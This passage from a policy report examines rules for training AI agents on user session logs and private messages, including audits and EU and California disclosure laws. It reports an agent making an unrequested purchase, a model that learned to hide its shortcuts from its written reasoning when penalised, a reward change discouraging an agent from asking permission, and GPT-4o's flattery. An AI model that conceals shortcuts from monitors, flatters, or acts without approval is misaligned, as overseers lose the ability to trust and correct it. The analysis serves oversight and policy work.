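| Only data about people who agreed | Only the price list allowed | Excluded | Allowed once Ruth's details are gone |
| Only steps a person approved | Depends on what counts as approval | Allowed | Excluded |
| No training in spending money | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
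| Safety work only | Allowed for that purpose | Allowed for that purpose | Allowed for that purpose |

A restriction by data source is the easiest to automate, because the system can detect when the agent opens a mailbox and label everything it retrieves. But the label also has to follow the information into summaries, the agent's reasoning and its later actions, which is difficult. Information about Ruth's surgery, for example, starts in an e-mail and ends up in a hotel booking. A rule that covers only the original messages would have the same weakness as Google's distinction between inboxes and summaries.

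OpenAI already has a rule of this kind. According to its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, it does not train its general models on data accessed directly from connected Google apps, even if the user allows training. The word "directly" makes it unclear whether the rule covers app data that appear in the conversation. OpenAI promises not to use such data when a user has turned training off, which implies that they may be less protected when training is on.

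Screenshots can also get around a source rule. Gemini can operate Android apps by looking at the screen, and Google may use those screenshots to improve its services if Keep activity is on. A message visible on the screen would reach Google without any connection to the messaging service.

A rule based on whose data appears in a log follows the Irish concern most closely, but it is hard to apply. The company would have to work out who appears in each log and whether they had agreed to training. If 30% of people had agreed, and agreement were independent, the chance that all five of Ana's friends had agreed would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. In practice, the rule would exclude nearly every group conversation. A company could instead remove the other people's words and keep the agent's actions, but that would be close to a source rule.

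A capability rule would forbid training in a particular skill, even on data that reveal nothing private. Someone who fears agents that spend money on their own might want such a rule for making purchases. It is the only one of the five that directly addresses which abilities improve. But it would still allow training on Ruth's e-mail for other skills, and it might not even stop the forbidden skill from improving. An agent that learns from coding sessions to plan ahead and recover from errors may also become better at making purchases.

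Limiting training to safety work would let a company learn from the mistake. It could use the booking to train a *monitor*, a separate model that watches for unrequested purchases, without using it to make the agent better at booking hotels. Anthropic draws a similar distinction when it uses conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. But someone would still have to process Ruth's e-mail, and "safety" can be defined broadly enough to include product improvements, since an agent that learns to ask before spending money is both safer and a better product.

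A company can also expand the purposes for which it uses data it already has. In October 2026, Google updated its privacy policy to clarify that it could use information from connected apps to personalize ads in some of its services (Sood, 2026, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*). Google still states in its Gemini notice that it does not use Gemini chats for ads. A purpose rule would need a definition of purpose that the company could not revise on its own.

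For private messages, the best starting point seems to be a rule based on where information came from, which still applies after the agent summarizes the information or acts on it. The company wouldn't have to identify every correspondent, and the rule would protect them whether or not they know about the agent. A narrow safety exception could cover serious incidents, provided the company first removes the other people's details.

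### Why approval is a poor dividing line

In Ana's session, a rule based on approval does almost the opposite of what one would want. The company may train on the approved reply, which contains her friends' plans, but has to discard the booking, the mistake the agent most needs to learn from. The rule sounds reasonable because the user at least saw what the agent was about to do.

The approval rate in Claude Code adds to the doubt. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most requests may well be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But approval does little to distinguish one action from another. A company that kept only approved requests would keep 93 of every 100, and it could not tell which ones the user had read.

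Many users don't see approval requests at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. A rule that accepts approval in advance would allow training on everything the agent did in those sessions, including things the user would have refused. If the rule instead required approval of each action, it would exclude all of those sessions. About 80% of new users' sessions would remain eligible, but fewer than 60% of the most experienced users' sessions, so with equal numbers of sessions from each group, the training data would tilt towards beginners.

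Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step in advance, so less approval doesn't necessarily mean less attention. Their interruptions and later corrections are better evidence of what they wanted than the permission they gave at the start.

Claude Code doesn't normally ask before it reads a file in the project, because reading changes nothing. But reading is when other people's information enters the log. A record of approvals shows mainly which actions might have damaged something. A company needs that information for security, but it is little help in judging whether the material is suitable for training.

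### Google's limit on training from written reasoning

Developers sometimes restrict their own training for reasons unrelated to privacy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people or monitors can check it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) explains why Google does not penalize a model for what it writes in this reasoning.

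In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to write less about shortcuts, so anyone who relied on the reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

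The same could happen with Ana's agent. Suppose that before booking a room, it reasons, "Ana has not asked for this, but rooms are running out." If training penalizes that sentence, the agent may learn to leave it out and book the room anyway. Penalizing only the booking keeps the sentence useful as a warning.

Google's rule therefore limits which parts of a log can affect the reward, but not which logs the company may collect. It would be a useful addition to a privacy rule but can't replace one, because written reasoning may repeat everything the agent has read. The policy is also voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check it. Google says it trains on information about how its models generated their responses. It could do this without penalizing written reasoning, but users can't see how it keeps the two apart.

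### The case against restrictions

The most worrying effect of a ban is the loss of safety data. In real use, agents make rare mistakes that nobody thought to simulate. If one session in 10,000 includes an unrequested purchase, a million sessions would contain about 100 examples, while 20,000 sessions from volunteers would contain about two, too few to train a reliable monitor.

However, a ban on training need not stop companies from keeping logs for investigations. For training, staff could rebuild the 100 cases with invented people and messages, keeping the agent's mistake and leaving out Ruth's surgery. This takes work and will lose some detail, but it seems worthwhile for serious mistakes. The narrow safety exception could cover cases that staff cannot reconstruct.

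Restrictions may also make products worse, because an agent that has never learned from real e-mail, with its half-finished plans and private jokes, may misunderstand people. There is also some evidence of wider economic harm. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that legal uncertainty has hindered AI development in Europe, and welcomes the omnibus proposal for that reason. But a clear ban on training on private messages would also remove uncertainty, and companies could perhaps plan around it more easily than around a balancing test whose result they have to guess.

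No company has published how much an assistant improves when it is trained on private e-mail. In coding, training on live sessions improved Cursor's agent by a few percent on measures the company chose. Users of an e-mail assistant would welcome a similar gain, but it is hard to see why the people who e-mail them should have to contribute to it.

Companies with many users outside Europe could gain an advantage. The GDPR applies to foreign companies when they serve people in Europe, but an American developer can still train on the e-mail of its American users and sell the resulting model in Europe. A developer whose users are mostly European does not have that option. The Irish commitments do not address this weakness of a regional rule.

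Looser rules might not help European companies, though. noyb argues that they would mainly benefit the American companies that already have the most data and the money to exploit it. If training on mailboxes were allowed, the company that runs a mailbox service would also have an advantage over its rivals, because it controls their access. In November 2026 Google introduced new controls on how AI assistants reach Gmail and its other workplace apps, and business customers and developers complained that these could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

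Critics can argue that restrictions achieve little because companies will use simulated mailboxes instead. A ban on training from logs may indeed do little to slow the growth of agents' abilities, but that doesn't justify using real messages. If simulated messages work nearly as well, real ones are not necessary, and the company fails the second step of the legitimate-interests test. If they work much worse, a ban would make agents less capable, and the company can at least claim that it needs the data. Opponents of restrictions therefore have to choose between arguing that a ban would have little effect and arguing that it would hold agents back. Only a comparison of models trained on real and simulated mail would show which is closer to the truth.

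### Checking and enforcing the limits

The Irish commission obtained its commitments by talking with the companies, and it says it will take further action if necessary. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) explains that the commission's ordinary supervision of AI is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. This supervision aims to find problems before a product launches. It can be faster than a lawsuit, and in this case the companies appear to have changed their plans within weeks. The regulator expects more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

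Voluntary talks work partly because the regulator can take a company to court or fine it. In 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. Kelly and O'Shea saw the case as a sign that the regulator was willing to escalate. The GDPR also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

To check a promise about training, an auditor needs records of where the data came from. When an agent opens an e-mail, the system could record the type of source, the time and the permission that applied, and attach that record to anything the agent derives from the message. Each training set would then come with a list of its sources. The auditor could trace randomly chosen sessions forward into training, or trace training examples back to the sessions they came from. The records would not need to contain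 the messages.

An auditor could also plant evidence. It would set up test mailboxes containing sentences with random codes, connect them to the agent, and ask it questions that make it read those sentences. Later it would check whether a new model found the planted codes more likely than others. Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed a measure for this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019):

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank,

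where N is the number of possible codes, and rank is the planted code's position when the model orders them from most to least likely. If there are a million possible codes and the planted one comes first, its exposure is about 20. A model that had never seen the code would have only a one in a million chance of producing that result.

If a company trained on a random 1% of sessions, 300 test sessions would give a 95% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Not finding the codes would be much weaker evidence than finding them, because a model may not memorize a sentence it has seen only once, de-identification may have removed the code, and the company might recognize the test accounts. Planted codes can show that a company broke its promise, but an auditor needs the internal records to confirm that the company kept it.

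American regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, is the closest precedent for data that a company wrongly kept. According to the FTC, Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The order required it to delete the retained photos and the models it had built with customers' photos. In 2022 a settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required its owner, WW International, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without parents' permission.

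Deletion takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. But both cases involved fairly specialized systems. A large language model may contain a small amount of unlawful data among trillions of words, and millions of people may depend on it. Companies know that a regulator would probably hesitate to order its destruction over a few thousand e-mails.

Good records would make a smaller remedy possible. If a company knew when the forbidden data entered training and had kept earlier copies of the model, it could return to the last copy made before then and train again from there. Frequent retraining makes this harder. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor does, completes 144 cycles in 30 days. If it discovers the mistake after a month, it has to discard that month of training, because every later version was built on the affected one. It therefore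 has good reason to check the source of its data before each cycle.

The Irish commitments would be easier to enforce if the commission published them. The FTC can act against a company that deceives the public about its privacy practices, and customers can hold a supplier to its published terms, but neither has much basis for enforcing a promise made privately to a regulator. Until the companies state publicly which messages, summaries and screenshots they exclude from training, only they and the Irish commission can judge whether they have kept their commitments.

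## Disclosure rules in the European Union and California

Two laws require AI developers to publicly describe their training data, including data from users. The European Union's AI Act has required this since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has since January 2026. Both laws reflect concern about copyright and privacy more than about what models learn to do. Readers can usually find out that a company trains on its users' data, but very little about what the company was trying to teach its model with that data.

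### What the EU asks about user data

The AI Act applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task. Each provider has to fill in a form that the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, and one short part of it deals with user data. That part has two yes-or-no questions:

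- Did the provider train the model on people's interactions with "the AI model", such as their prompts?
- Did it train the model on data from people's interactions with its other services or products?

If a provider answers yes, it gives a general description of the services it used to collect the data and ticks boxes for text, images, video and audio. Any further comment is optional. The instructions list mail services and social media as examples, so a company that trained on its users' e-mail would have to disclose that here, whether or not the GDPR allowed the training.

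Providers leave customer data off the form if they use it to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. If users license their data in a commercial deal, the provider reports it with other licensed material rather than with other user data, and only has to state that such deals exist and tick the types of media. Selling members' session logs through a cooperative, as Vincent suggested, could therefore make the logs' use in training harder for the public to see.

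Processing can also make it unclear which category data belongs in. When Meta generates new replies to a logged conversation and trains on the best one, the context comes from a user and the reply from a model. The Commission has companies report *synthetic data* separately. This is data produced by AI models, including the scores a model gives during reinforcement learning. A company whose judge model turns users' complaints into rewards could reasonably report some of the result as synthetic data.

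The form covers almost nothing about steering. Providers don't have to disclose their exact mix of sources. They report the total size of their text data in one of three bands, and can leave out *dynamic* datasets, which keep changing, such as a stream of user sessions. The top band starts at 10 trillion tokens. According to an analysis by Maynard, it includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also an open model with only three billion parameters. The Commission explicitly excludes selecting data to make a model more capable from the part on removing illegal content.

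### When the EU rule applies

Providers must publish a summary of a model's training data by the day of release if the model entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. For older models, the deadline is 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary form properly, but it does not check whether particular content was in the training data.

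Most large companies seem to have waited for enforcement before publishing their summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found that more than six months after the Commission published its form, none of the major providers with updated models had published a summary. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. GPT-6 Astra came out a month after enforcement began, and OpenAI had its summary ready the day before release.

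Blankvoort and Pandit's research group has since found 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance. The threat of fines has evidently led providers to publish summaries, but it is less clear whether it can make them publish informative ones, because a provider can answer every question about user data without revealing much.

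### What California asks

AB 2013 applies to anyone who develops a generative AI system and offers it to Californians, for money or free. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its training data before release, and again before each substantial modification. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for the summary, most of which could bear on user data:

- who supplied or owns the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
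- how the data further the system's intended purpose
- roughly how many data points there are, and of what types, including the types of label
- whether they include personal information or *aggregate consumer information*, which describes groups of people without identifying anyone
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when it collected the data, whether collection continues, and when it first used them

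As written, California's law requires more disclosure about steering than the EU's rules do. The item on intended purpose comes close to requiring developers to say which abilities the data are meant to improve. The item on labels could cover rewards, because a coding company that marks each edit as accepted, rejected or still in place a week later has labelled its data. But the legislature did not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, and *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, notes that there is still no official guidance on this.

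The items on personal data also have a gap. California's privacy law counts properly de-identified records of individuals as neither personal information nor aggregate information. A developer that had removed every identifier from a million session logs could therefore answer no to both questions, though it would still have to name its users as a source.

Enforcement is uncertain too. Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* notes that AB 2013 specifies no penalty or means of enforcement, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices.

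xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Loring (2026), a lawyer, stresses that this was not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The appeal was still pending in July, when CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an American policy group, gave the deadline for outside briefs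 and predicted a decision later in the year.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on users' chats, but they answered the EU's first question differently. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered no to training on interactions with the model and yes to training on data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as examples. Anthropic answered yes to both in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

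OpenAI probably took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public had not yet used. That reading is defensible, but it makes the question nearly useless, since almost any provider could answer no on the day of release. The Commission's introduction to the questions refers to interactions with a provider's "AI models and/or systems", and the plural suggests that the Commission also wanted to know about chats with earlier models. Someone who compared only the ticked boxes could conclude that OpenAI does not learn from people's prompts.

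OpenAI also used the same description of its user data, apart from the model's name, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Other entries did change. For example, the amount of video moved up a band between the GPT-5.2 summary and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). But readers can't tell from the three documents whether OpenAI greatly increased its use of Codex sessions over those nine months or stopped using them.

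OpenAI's statement for California, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is even shorter, covering all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. OpenAI gives the purpose of the data as helping its systems "better understand human language and the world". Anthropic's California statement follows the law's list item by item, but according to Goodwin, it also describes user data only as a general category.

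Google and Meta have also published EU summaries, and Google posted a California statement by the January deadline. The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. In the same order, Meta's for Muse Spark received a C and a D+, OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's for Opus 5 a C and a D+, and xAI's for Grok 4.5 a C and a C. Small open-source developers have the best grades. Cursor is not on the lab's list of published summaries or its list of missing ones.

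Companies have often revealed more about user data in documents that neither law requires than in their required disclosures. The table compares the required statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with what Google, Meta and Cursor have disclosed in privacy notices and research.

| Company and document | Chats | Telemetry and feedback | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU summary | ChatGPT, subject to settings and opt-outs | Nothing specific | Codex, on the same terms |
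| OpenAI, California statement | Information users "provide or generate", with an opt-out | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, EU summary | Chats, if the user allows training or sends feedback | Ratings and bug reports | Coding sessions, on the same terms as chats |
| xAI, EU summary | Interactions with Grok | Cursor "workflow data", outside the user-data part | Possibly within the workflow data |
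| Google, Gemini notice and help pages | Saved chats, if Keep activity is on | Feedback, even if it is off | Summaries and excerpts from connected apps |
| Meta, research papers | Conversations with its chatbots | Hearts, thumbs-up and whether users reply | Outside the papers' subject |
| Cursor, data-use page and research posts | Prompts and code, if Privacy Mode is off | Actions in the editor | Composer sessions, which it turns into rewards |

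Anthropic also states that it may train on employees' use of models it has not released. This is useful to know because those employees may steer a model before any customer has tried it. However, Anthropic does not list the products that supply its user data, as the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) points out. The lab scored the user-data part of that summary at 45% for transparency and 50% for usefulness.

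Cursor may not have had to file a summary in the EU. It built Composer 2 on another developer's model, and under the AI Act a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is large enough. If Cursor's change was large enough, its summary would cover only the data used for the modification. That could make the summary unusually informative about users' sessions, because it would not also cover trillions of tokens of web text.

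### An invented entry

Suppose a company called Larch sells a coding agent named Tern, along with a code editor and a chatbot. It could fill in the EU's user-data part like this:

| What the Commission asks | Larch's answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on interactions with the model? | Yes |
| Trained on data from other services or products? | Yes |
| Which services or products? | Our code editor and chatbot, for users on personal plans who have not opted out |
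| Types of media | Text, images |
| Additional comments (optional) | We remove personal information before training |

This is at least as detailed as the real entries. But Larch could truthfully give the same answers in two different cases. In one, it used a few thousand chats to teach Tern to explain its code more clearly. In the other, it drew half of its reinforcement learning from session logs, including the steps Tern took without approval, and rewarded Tern for finishing jobs without stopping to ask. The difference would matter a good deal to customers, employers and safety researchers.

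Adding the share of training data that came from users would help only if Larch gave it for each training stage. Suppose Tern's general training used 15 trillion tokens, none of them from users, and its reinforcement learning used 60 billion, of which 30 billion came from session logs. Users then supplied about 0.2% of all the data, but half of the data in the stage that did most to determine how Tern behaves as an agent. If Larch published only the 0.2% figure, readers could greatly underestimate how much user data influenced that behavior.

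A reader also couldn't work out the rewards from a list of sources. A developer could use the same log to reward Tern for passing tests, for writing code that is still in place after a week, or for never being interrupted by the user, and each reward would push Tern in a different direction. Meta trained three chatbots with different weights on hearts, and the Commission's form would look identical for all three.

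### What a disclosure about steering would add

A form that showed how a company steers its model would need at least four more entries: the types of log, the measures used as rewards, the abilities the company wants to improve, and the changes since the last statement. Tern's entries might read as follows, with the shares and weights added.

| Entry | Larch's answer | Who sees it | Who could act on it |
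|---|---|---|---|
| Types of log | Session logs, including unapproved steps; accepted and rejected edits | Public | Users could opt out; employers could ban personal accounts |
| Share from users | None of general training; half of reinforcement learning | Public, in bands | Privacy regulators could decide where to look first |
| Reward measures | Job finished; code kept for a week | Public | Researchers could test for likely side effects |
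| Weights | 0.7 and 0.3 | Regulator | The regulator could check them against the company's stated aims |
| Capability targets | Three hours of work without help, up from one | Public | Safety testers could prepare harder tests; customers could tighten permissions |
| Changes | No longer rewards asking before a risky command | Public | Business customers could test Tern again before upgrading |

The last entry may be the most valuable. Suppose the previous version of Tern earned 0.6 for finishing a job, 0.3 for code that lasted a week and 0.1 for asking before a risky command. Some users don't reply for hours, so asking lowers the chance of finishing by 10 percentage points. If it has no effect on whether the code lasts, the net reward for asking was

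0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.04.

Larch then drops the reward for asking and raises the one for finishing to 0.7. The net reward becomes

0 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.07.

Training used to encourage Tern to ask, and now discourages it from asking. The types of data, the products and the privacy settings have not changed.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a real change of this kind. If the company had announced on the day of release that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, researchers who had already published on the danger would have known to test for flattery. They might not have found it much sooner than ordinary users, who noticed within days, but the cause would have been public from the start. Researchers would have had more of a head start if the fault had been less obvious than flattery or slower to appear.

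A company that updates its model often should compare each new version with the one in its last statement, because small changes add up. The Commission requires a new summary every six months if a provider keeps training its model on data that change the summary's content, or sooner if the change is significant. California requires a new disclosure for a substantial modification, which includes retraining that materially changes how a system performs. At Cursor's pace of one training cycle every five hours, a company completes about 880 cycles in six months. If each version works 0.1% longer without asking than the one before, the last will work about 2.4 times as long as the first (1.001⁸⁸⁰), though no single update was substantial.

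A company can't predict everything that training will improve, but it can report which capabilities it was targeting and what it measured afterwards, including the abilities that got worse, as Meta did for its characters.

### Public statements and confidential reports

EU regulators can already get some of this information confidentially. Under the AI Act, most providers have to keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, what their model is designed to optimize for, and give it to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore ask OpenAI or Anthropic which user reactions count as rewards. Ordinary users have only the public summary, but businesses that build on a model can also get some documentation. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page has a form for requesting it.

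A confidential report can contain exact weights, samples of logs and results from failed versions, which no company would post on its website. A regulator can also compare it with the company's internal records. But its value depends on whether the regulator has enough staff to read it and the will to act on it, and outsiders can't judge either. The Irish commitments on private messages have the same weakness.

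A published list of training rewards reaches people a regulator would not think to ask. A programmer, for example, may see from it why an agent keeps rewriting working code. It seems best for developers to publish the names of the reward measures and file their weights confidentially, provided the regulator publicly confirms that the published list matches the filing. California would need a new law for this, since AB 2013 covers only what developers post on their own websites.

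### Objections to disclosure

Companies object most strongly that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Goodwin calls the selection and processing of data a model's "secret recipe" and reports developers' concern that rivals could reconstruct a training strategy from overly detailed statements. This is a fair objection to publishing reward formulas, but a weaker one to naming what the rewards measure. Cursor has described some of Composer's rewards, and Meta's researchers published the exact weights they gave to hearts. Neither company would have done so if the general idea of such a reward were its main advantage over competitors. A company can also disclose that it trains on user sessions without giving rivals the sessions themselves, which are harder to copy.

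The Commission took the trade-secret objection seriously when it wrote its form, perhaps too seriously. Open Future, a European group that had proposed its own version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced exact figures on the size and make-up of datasets with broad ranges. The Commission could ask for more about user data without exposing trade secrets. It could replace its first question with one about interactions with any of the provider's models, and ask separately about chats, telemetry and agent sessions.

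Publishing measures also makes manipulation easier. If outsiders know that Tern earns a reward for code that lasts a week, they could open accounts and keep bad code on purpose. Among a million ordinary sessions, 100 planted ones would make little difference. But if only 500 real sessions involve some rare database, 100 planted ones would make up a sixth of the total. Larch should therefore keep its filters and thresholds confidential. Keeping the measures themselves secret would protect it less, since anyone can guess that a coding company rewards code that people keep.

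Companies may also game disclosure rules by choosing measures that look good on paper. Larch could publish "code quality" as its target while its staff worked towards fewer interruptions. Standard definitions would make this harder, as would requiring companies to report the measures that decide a release as well as those used in training. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o largely because it did well in A/B tests, which a list of training rewards would not have included.

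Hardly anyone reads such statements. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare data disclosures to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Many people who want to read the EU summaries would struggle to find them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that specialists found some summaries only by accident, and that OpenAI kept its own on a general help page instead of with its model documentation.

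A label can work even if few shoppers read it. In a 2019 review of food-labelling studies, Shangguan and colleagues found that manufacturers had cut artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%, though that estimate rests on only a few studies. Trans fat content was a single number that companies could lower and critics could compare. The user-data part of the EU summary contains no such number, so companies have little to gain by improving their answers. If companies reported the share of rewards that depend on users' approval, or the number of hours an agent is meant to work alone, journalists and large customers could compare the figures.

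The few people who read the summaries are already finding faults. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that OpenAI had published a summary for one model in its GPT-5.6 family but not for another. A smaller fault is that OpenAI dates the start of its web crawling to about 2018 in its summary for GPT-5.5 but to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, in the one for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can spot a mistake like that by comparing two documents, but a false answer about session logs would probably come to light only if the AI Office asked for the company's records or an employee spoke up.
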